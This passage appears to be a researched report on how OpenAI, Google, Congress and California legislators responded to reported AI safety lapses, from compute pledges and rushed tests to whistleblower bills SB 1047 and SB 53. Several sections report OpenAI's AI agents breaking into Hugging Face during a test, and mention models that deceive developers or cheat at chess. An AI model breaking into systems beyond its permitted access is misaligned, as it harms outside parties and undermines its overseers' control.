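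In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which was the nearest thing to a public answer. Outsiders could now read the rules against retaliation that Kwon had only described. But the policy gave no figures, and it came three months after the letter from Schatz's group. Grassley and Trahan later turned to legislation.

### Early access for the government

OpenAI kept Kwon's promise about early access within a month. On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department that tested advanced models, announced agreements with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. It would work with the companies to study the models' abilities and risks, and would suggest safety improvements.

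The senators probably did not cause this. After Kwon's reply, Altman wrote on X that his team "has been working" with the institute, and the two sides could hardly have begun talks on 22 July and been close to a deal nine days later. Anthropic also signed on the same day as OpenAI, although all three letters were addressed to Altman alone. The institute had its own reasons to want such agreements, which built on a 2023 executive order and on the companies' commitments to the White House. At most, the letter may have given OpenAI a reason to announce the talks early or to finish them faster.

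Warren and Trahan had asked whether the institute would be able to delay or halt a release. The terms the institute announced covered access, research and feedback, but did not include that power. They were set out in a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI could therefore have withdrawn without breaking any law.

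OpenAI did not withdraw from its agreement, even after a new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new priorities. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a Commerce Department spokesperson described the partnership with OpenAI as ongoing. By then the centre had renegotiated the 2024 agreements, signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do without them.

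In June 2026 the government went beyond seeking access and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the administration approve customers one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). This was close to the power Warren and Trahan had asked about, but the administration was making a request, not exercising a right under the 2024 agreement.

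Early access to models counts as a lasting change, but senators and the public now have fewer published test results to read. By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described how its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

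### The Safety and Security Committee

Kwon also cited OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, which was then reviewing the company's safeguards. The board had formed it on 28 May, eight weeks before Schatz's group wrote. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) had already promised a 90-day review and a later public update when it announced the committee, so the senators did not prompt either of them.

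The senators may have had some influence on the outcome. They asked whether OpenAI would bring independent experts into its governance, and gave this committee as an example. On 8 August OpenAI (2024) announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety, was joining both the board and the committee. This was seventeen days after the letter, a short time to find and appoint a director, so OpenAI had probably approached him before the letter arrived.

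The larger change came on 16 September, when Kolter became chair of a committee made up only of outside directors and Altman left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) presented these changes as the result of the committee's own review, but nothing in the May announcement suggested that Altman would leave after less than four months. His role in supervising his own company's launches was an obvious target for criticism, and the senators were among several groups of critics that summer. The change fits the senators' question well, but no direct evidence shows that the question caused it.

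The committee kept its new powers, and OpenAI (2025) confirmed its authority to delay releases in a February report on the company's voluntary commitments. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a condition of letting it proceed. Until then, the committee had depended on a decision that OpenAI's board could reverse. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, reports that Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had held up releases at other times, and that the company had not pushed back.

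This is better evidence than a company statement because Kolter gave it in court, but it does not show how serious the problems were or how long the delays lasted. The campaign also found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff to help it oversee the company.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company said the committee would oversee the investigation, but didn't say whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. In September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked Altman when the committee had first heard of the breaches and whether OpenAI had ever rejected the committee's recommendations.

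### The hearing of 17 September 2024

One day after OpenAI announced the stronger committee, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal heard from four witnesses who had worked inside AI companies. Two came from OpenAI: William Saunders, a former researcher who had signed the June open letter, and Helen Toner, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The other two were Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

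OpenAI did not answer when Schatz's group asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. Saunders later told the Senate in testimony that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have got around the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He was describing the period before he left, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. Toner told the senators that people inside the leading companies took the prospect of human-level AI much more seriously than the public realised.

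Both witnesses could speak partly because they had left OpenAI. The company had released former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May, which made it less risky for them to criticise it at a public hearing. The senators did not need OpenAI's cooperation to hear the testimony, but the hearing placed no obligation on the company, and by late 2026 Congress had passed no law on the witnesses' main concerns.

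### What a letter can do without a subpoena

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and a company that defies it risks a finding of contempt, but individual members have no such power. Schatz and his colleagues wrote as individual senators, and Grassley signed as the senior minority member of the Budget Committee, so neither could compel an answer alone. A federal law makes it a crime to lie to Congress in writing, but for matters like these it covers only investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. It is unclear whether the law would have covered a false reply to the Schatz letter.

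A letter can still put a company on record. Before 31 July, OpenAI's position on its old contracts was scattered across emails to former staff, posts by Altman and statements to reporters. Kwon collected much of it in a signed letter. Eight days later, Warren and Trahan quoted that letter and based three of their five main questions on its claims about the hotline, the handbook and the contracts. They also cited Kwon's statement that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve models above a certain capability threshold, and asked what the threshold was. A vague answer to one member of Congress can thus prompt a sharper question from another. Reporters, courts and state officials can also use the record, and creating it takes Congress very little effort.

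Companies can also answer such letters with little effort. Kwon needed only nine days to reply because he could mostly describe things that OpenAI had already done or announced. He skipped the question about tender offers, and the company faced no consequences. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the Schatz letter the day it came out but called for comprehensive safety legislation in the same statement. Recipients can also ignore a letter altogether. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) noted that the White House had not replied to one of her letters about public support for AI companies.

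The events of 2024 support both views, though the second explains more of what happened. The letters led OpenAI to state its promises more clearly and may have sped up some of its paperwork, but they did not obtain the figures and documents an outsider would need to judge the company's conduct.

Two years later, OpenAI's answers to Congress were not much fuller. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Altman on 10 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside investigations that were already public. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine unresolved matters, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. He gave the company until 15 September to address them.

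## Which reports did the companies absorb without changing course?

OpenAI is not known to have changed any rule or practice in response to the 2024 stories about its computing pledge, its hurried safety tests and a hack it had not disclosed. Stories in 2025 about shorter tests at OpenAI and missing safety documents at Google had little more effect, although Google later gave the British government earlier access to a new model. Some of the companies' answers were reasonable, and a few of the lapses may have been too small to justify reform.

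### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Compute is processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* described a new team called Superalignment as the company's main bet, but said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

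Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to a fifth of that capacity. The team depended on a budget that OpenAI reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between resets. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

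That source also said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, and suggested three possible readings. Invented numbers show how much the readings differ. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023 and meant to run them all for four years. They would supply 400 chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
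|---|---|---|
| 20% of the chips every year | 20 chip-years | 80 chip-years |
| 5% of the chips every year | 5 chip-years | 20 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1 chip-year | 20 chip-years |

If the team had used three chips in the first year, OpenAI would have been far short on the first reading, somewhat short on the second, and ahead of schedule on the third. Kahn didn't report how much the team got, so his story shows a breach only on the first reading.

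All three readings apply the 20% to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company kept acquiring chips. If it started with 100 chips and doubled its stock every year, it would run 100, 200, 400 and then 800 chips, for a total of 1,500 chip-years over four years. Safety would get about 5% of that total under the most generous reading and just over 1% under the other two. Someone who had heard only that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power might expect safety to get 300 chip-years.

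What the chips are for also matters. Suppose OpenAI did set aside 20 of every 100 chips each year. If they were all for Superalignment, the team would have 20. If they were for safety work in general, filters, bias tests and misuse checks for current products might take 15, other researchers two, and the team three. In both cases, OpenAI could truthfully report that 20% of its chips went to safety.

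In the summer of 2024 OpenAI adopted the broader version. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI would keep its 20% promise for safety-related research "over multiple years", in NDTV's paraphrase, and that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company. Altman wrote the same on X the next day, beginning "as we said last july", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next*.

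OpenAI was right that it had never reserved the chips for one team, but it had not promised them to safety in general either. The 2023 announcement said the 20% was for work on superintelligence, and it described this effort as an addition to the company's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT.

In their U.S. Senate letter, the senators asked whether OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety", leaving out both superintelligence and the July 2023 cut-off. This wording made the question easier for Kwon, who could say yes without discussing what the Superalignment team had received. The senators also asked what steps the company was taking, and he gave no figures. In September, Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. No lawmaker is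 known to have obtained a figure for what the team received.

OpenAI had a reason for using its chips elsewhere. After Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would concentrate more on testing the models it was building than on theories about future ones. That view of safety research is defensible and would have been a good argument for revising the pledge openly, but OpenAI instead said that the pledge had always been broader.

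The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically keep its 2023 promise by fulfilling most of it near the end. It is not known to have published figures that would let outsiders check.

### Less time for safety tests

OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before it had begun testing the model for catastrophic risks. "We basically failed at the process," one person told The Washington Post.

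In the company's defense, a representative of the preparedness team, which runs these tests, said that one week had been enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for a few weeks and had lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

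The fallback plan made the short schedule less dangerous, but only if a result was clearly alarming. A tester who gets an ambiguous result usually needs to run more tests, and a week leaves little time for that. OpenAI had also warned the internal advisers who review the results that they would have limited time.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. A White House spokeswoman said President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments. Grassley quoted the story in his letter but asked nothing about testing.

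Held promised testers more time without saying how much, and nine months later the Financial Times reported that they were getting less. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story on 11 April, saying that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but now had less than a week in some cases, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* noted that outside groups had the same short deadlines. Some researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

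Testing can take fewer days without getting worse, because automated tests can do in hours what took human evaluators weeks, and testers can reuse questions and equipment from one model to the next. A modest update also needs less checking than a new model. These factors save less time when experts have to probe a model by hand for a dangerous ability, since it takes time to find out what a new model can do. An outsider would need a list of the tests OpenAI ran for each model and the ones it dropped to tell whether the company had become more efficient or more careless.

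When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to a new edition of the Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. A former employee told the newsletter that even while working at OpenAI, "I could never really tell what we had promised". No government is known to have acted on the story.

The reporting may still have had an effect that came late or that outsiders can't see. The board's safety committee gained the power to delay releases two months after the GPT-4o story. It formally asked for a delay twice, which may have given testers more time, but nothing in the public record connects those requests to the story.

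### The undisclosed hack

According to The Star, a hacker entered OpenAI's messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. American laws requiring companies to disclose breaches mostly cover personal data. OpenAI had lost no customer information, so it probably had no legal duty to tell the public.

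After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The company fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real reason was political. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation".

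Bourgeois had thus publicly acknowledged that at least one employee had raised concerns about cybersecurity. When Kwon replied to the senators later that month, he did not answer their question about whether employees had raised such concerns.

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had also recently appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety committee. It appointed him before the story appeared, so the story did not cause the appointment.

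By contrast, OpenAI patched a smaller problem that same week, in an app that had left users' conversations unencrypted (Fortune, 2024). Users could check both the flaw and the repair, but the weaknesses behind the 2023 hack were inside OpenAI, where outsiders couldn't see them or any repair. The company may well have tightened its security afterwards without announcing it.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's approach to disclosing incidents without an outside victim has not changed much since 2023. In July 2026 it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could have announced the break-in first. Casar complained that OpenAI would not describe earlier episodes in May and June or say how many there were. Casar also complained that OpenAI's reply to Congress named no law enforcement or government agency that it had told about the break-in. OpenAI may have told one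 privately.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders helped assess them. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report in apparent*, pointed to two earlier pledges that also seemed to apply, one to the White House and one under a G7 code of conduct.

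Google said on 2 April that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would come with the production version. But Google had already given the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

The card appeared on 16 April, a week after the story by Nolan and Kahn. It was only six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of results from specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google had promised a card before the story came out, so the story probably sped up the card's release by a few days at most.

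The dispute then moved to who had tested the model. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had broken the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and had explicitly broken its promise to explain the role of outsiders. The second charge is stronger, because Google did not answer when reporters asked directly whether the British or American government had tested the model. On the first charge, Google said it had run its own tests before release, and the promise required it to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

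British officials responded mildly. In July, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Clark, *Google*, 2025). On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter published by PauseAI (2025). They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*, 2025).

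Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, but it did not announce a timetable. In April it had not told Fortune who tested the model, but it now told TIME that the testers had included Britain's AI Security Institute and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that the institute had received the model only after the release, which was worse than the letter had alleged, because by then a government tester can't help prevent a dangerous release.

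Google seems to have handled its next major model differently. The question behind another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), referred to Google giving the institute access to Gemini 3 before deployment, though the minister declined to give a running commentary on tests. In February 2026 the government said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), that Google DeepMind would deepen its work with the institute. The parliamentarians' letter may have contributed, but Google had shared earlier generations of Gemini with the institute and may simply have resumed doing so. It is therefore unclear whether Google absorbed this story or changed course because of it.

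Other companies had similar lapses and got less attention. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first model card. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model". By the end of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had not released one for Grok 4, which came out in July. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

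### Disputes over OpenAI's safety policy in 2026

OpenAI faced two similar complaints about its Preparedness Framework in 2026. In February, critics said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that the framework required against a model deceiving its developers. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

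The models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed, but saw room for dispute. OpenAI's policy mentions unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the models exploited may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say which level applied, and Casar was still asking in September.

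This time OpenAI did change course, pausing training for two weeks and introducing controls that raise the computing needs of some parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks and announces new* (2026). OpenAI said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underlined their urgency. The press probably played only a small part in these changes, since OpenAI had disclosed the break-in itself and had to answer to another company. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

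### Why did so little change?

The exit agreements and the Hugging Face break-in are useful comparisons, because OpenAI clearly changed course after both.

| Case | Evidence outsiders could check | Identifiable victim | Staff money at stake | Known change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | Leaked contracts | Former staff | Yes | Yes |
| 20% pledge | The pledge, but no budget | None | No | None |
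| Shorter tests | None | None | No | None |
| 2023 hack | None | OpenAI itself | No | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The missing model card | None | No | Possibly, with Gemini 3 |
| Hugging Face | Published investigations | Hugging Face | No | Yes |

The threat to employees' equity explains much of why OpenAI changed its exit agreements, because it gave employees a personal reason to confront their managers. The Superalignment researchers lost chips rather than savings, and those who were unhappy enough resigned. But OpenAI also changed its practices after the Hugging Face break-in, when no employee's equity was in danger, so the company does not change only when staff money is threatened.

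The lack of an outside victim fits the cases better. Nobody outside OpenAI could show that a hurried test or a stolen forum post had hurt them, whereas Hugging Face could show harm from the break-in. But the break-in was also far more serious than the other lapses, and the evidence for it was much better, so we can't tell from it what a victim alone would have achieved.

Documents had the most effect when the company could not dispute them. Piper could publish the exit terms with executives' signatures on them, while Kahn had six anonymous sources and no budget document. Anyone who looked could see that Google's model card was missing, and Google did produce it, but it did not set a timetable for future cards. Good evidence may therefore get a company to fix one lapse without getting it to adopt a rule.

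Vague promises helped the companies answer the reports. OpenAI could broaden "superintelligence alignment" to mean safety in general, and Google could call a public release experimental. But vagueness does much less to explain why the companies did not change course, because OpenAI had made no promise to disclose hacks and absorbed that story just as easily.

Officials did so little because the companies had broken no law. Senators and ministers could ask questions and express expectations, but they had no penalty to threaten. OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements without a court order, so pressure from people inside a company can work without a law. Hardly any insiders applied such pressure in the cases where companies did not change course.

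The risk of falling behind probably mattered too. OpenAI could give up the exit terms with little effect on its work, but setting aside a fifth of its chips, or testing for several more weeks before every launch, would have slowed it down while its rivals kept going. It accepted that kind of slowdown in August 2026, after its own models had attacked another company.

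## How did the reporting shape California's whistleblower protections?

California's effort to protect AI whistleblowers began before the news stories of 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had a whistleblower clause in his AI safety bill, SB 1047, more than five weeks before Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. Former OpenAI employees then probably helped to broaden the clause, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which protects some AI employees who report dangers even if their company has broken no law. Legislators narrowed the bill shortly before it passed, and it does not address threats to vested equity, the issue that first brought AI whistleblowing into the news.

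### The clause before the Vox story

SB 1047 would have made developers of very powerful AI models write safety plans, test for dangerous abilities and keep the means to shut a model down. Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024, a developer could not stop employees from telling the state's attorney general that it was breaking these rules, or punish them for doing so. This protected employees who had reasonable cause for their belief, even if they were mistaken. The developer also had to tell staff about these rights.

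SB 1047's whistleblower clause built on Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report violations of the law. That section did little for AI employees in 2024, because few laws dealt with AI safety. The bill would have created safety duties for companies, and neglecting one would have been a violation that employees could report.

The next version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dated 16 April, would have required developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and show the reports to directors and officers at least once a quarter. It also extended the whistleblower clause to corporate officers, and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on a model's dangerous abilities. Wiener was therefore already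 expanding the protections a month before Vox's first report.

### How former OpenAI employees entered the debate

According to the legislative tracker BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), legislators amended the bill five times before the Vox story and five times after it. The clearest sign that OpenAI's troubles influenced the later versions is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. It opens with three paragraphs from the "Right to Warn" letter that current and former AI employees had published two weeks earlier. The committee staff got the letter's date wrong and overlooked the signatories from Google, but used it to argue that AI companies had too little obligation to share what they knew about risks.

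At that point the clause still covered only violations of the bill, and employees could report them only to the attorney general. According to the analysis, Wiener had promised to expand the protections with the help of the Assembly Judiciary Committee. He seems to have done so by 12 August, when The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that the protections had grown after a recommendation from the privacy committee. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, also let employees report to the state's labor commissioner. More importantly, it let them report a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" even if the developer was following every rule.

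This change filled the gap that Lawrence Lessig, the June group's legal adviser, had described to The New York Times. The order of events and the committee's use of the letter suggest that the June group helped bring it about. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the clause had already grown in April, and committee staff may have picked a topical letter to introduce a recommendation they would have made anyway. They also quoted the letter rather than the Times story published the same day, so the newspaper probably contributed by making the letter widely known.

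The influence of Vox's stories on the bill is harder to trace. The committee explained its other changes at length but did not mention the exit agreements. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign one, became a well-known example in the debate. He told a reporter that he did not think OpenAI should be trusted to follow its own procedures, and The Markup presented him as the kind of employee the bill would protect. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that company policy already protected employees' right to raise issues, and she had said much the same to the press after Senator Grassley's letter. Unlike a policy the company can rewrite, SB 1047 would have given employees a right they could enforce.

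OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate the most advanced AI. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, responded with a public letter supporting the bill.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, quotes his reasons. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait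 for a catastrophe before acting.

None of these objections concerned whistleblowers. In the passages that the June 2024 analysis quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce had likewise objected to other parts of the bill, such as the shutdown requirement. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news organisation, 165 industry opponents had lobbied in Sacramento. The whistleblower clause failed because it was part of a much more contentious bill, so Wiener could reintroduce it on its own.

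### SB 53 begins with whistleblowers

Wiener did roughly that in early 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025) describes SB 53 as it stood on 27 March. The bill then combined whistleblower protections with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which was meant to give academics and start-ups access to the kind of hardware AI companies own.

Employees could report a "critical risk", which meant a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, a crime that a model committed largely on its own, or a model's escape from human control. They could also report that their company had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. Employees could report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or a colleague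 with the power to investigate.

An employee who suffered retaliation could sue, and the bill made such a case easier to win. Suppose a researcher makes a report to the attorney general, and two weeks later the company dismisses them, citing poor performance. The researcher would have to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Without this rule, an employee would have to disprove the company's explanation, usually with documents the company holds.

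Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a passage that the Senate committee reprinted, they argued that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to notice a dangerous product, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. The sponsors cited broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which could discourage an employee even from contacting the government. Like Lessig, they pointed out that dangerous behaviour at an AI company may be legal.

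The argument about contracts closely resembles what Vox reported and what OpenAI's whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission. But neither the sponsors' passage nor the committee's own analysis mentions those events. The only news story the Senate Judiciary Committee cited was a Washington Post article about academics who could not afford enough computing power. OpenAI's exit agreements were well known in this debate by April 2025, so the sponsors may have seen no need to cite them. The reporting probably made their argument easier to believe, although no document shows that it prompted the bill.

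The committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate later passed the bill by 37 votes to 0.

### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating advanced AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025.

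The group observed that whistleblower laws in many industries focus on violations of the law. It gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but legal. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports that employees make in good faith. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the group favoured covering contractors and third parties as well as employees.

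The example is close to what OpenAI employees had told The Washington Post about the launch of GPT-4o, but the passage the Assembly's privacy committee relied on does not name any company. The advice was valuable to Wiener mostly because Newsom had commissioned it and would find it awkward to reject a bill based on his own experts' report.

Wiener then broadened SB 53 to also require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The July version gave whistleblowers the most protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered contractors and the outside organisations that companies hire to assess catastrophic risks. It also banned contracts that would prevent a protected report. This ban would have addressed part of the problem in the sponsors' letter, though a company could still have paid departing staff not to criticise it in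 public.

The privacy committee's analysis of this version cites news stories about deepfakes, chatbots on Reddit and an AI model that cheated at chess, but none about how OpenAI treated its staff. A footnote names Kokotajlo, but only as an author of a forecast about the future of AI. The Assembly Judiciary Committee was mainly responsible for reviewing the whistleblower section, so the missing citation is only weak evidence that the reporting had no influence. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) records that both committees had approved the bill with no votes against.

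### The amendments of September 2025

Between 2 and 5 September, legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill with wording that made it harder to qualify for protection, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The bill had changed so much since July that the Assembly sent it back to the privacy committee for another hearing on 11 September, the committee's chair explained (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

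For that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) listed the changes made to the bill since the July vote "to address opposition concerns". The bill no longer gave contractors whistleblower protection. The maximum fine for breaking its other rules had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and it no longer required independent audits from 2030.

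The new wording also allowed only a "covered employee" to report a danger that broke no law. The bill defined this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which companies would have to report to the state. These incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model, injury caused by loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

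It is not publicly known who proposed this definition. Wiener had written to several AI companies over the summer to ask for suggestions. Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic later publicly supported the law, but that doesn't show it had asked for weaker protections. Wiener could not recall the details of the late changes, and the senator's office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees in which opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but it disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or the senator's staff. Given the letters and the committee's remark about opposition, industry pressure is the most likely cause.

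Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, said if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. Gandhi also took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and to avoid being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers.

This argument has some force, because a lawsuit takes a company's time and money even if the company wins, and someone who sees only a small part of a project may misjudge the danger. But the bill protected reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, not to newspapers. It also exempted whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general from California's public records law, and required officials to consider trade secrets before sharing those reports with other agencies. The concern about secrets is a particularly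 weak reason to leave out contractors, because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in unreleased models, so they already know the secrets.

Other supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said the protections had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. Politics was probably also a reason to accept the changes, since Newsom had already vetoed one ambitious bill. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after that veto.

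| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Employees, contractors, board members, officers | Employees, contractors, third parties | Any employee for violations of law; covered employees for catastrophic risks |
| What they may report | Violations of the bill; unreasonable risk of critical harm | Critical risks; false statements about managing them | Risky conduct, even if legal | Violations of law, including SB 53; specific dangers from catastrophic risks |
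| To whom | Attorney general, labor commissioner | Attorney general, federal authorities, colleagues who can act | Left to legislators | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can act; for violations, any government agency |
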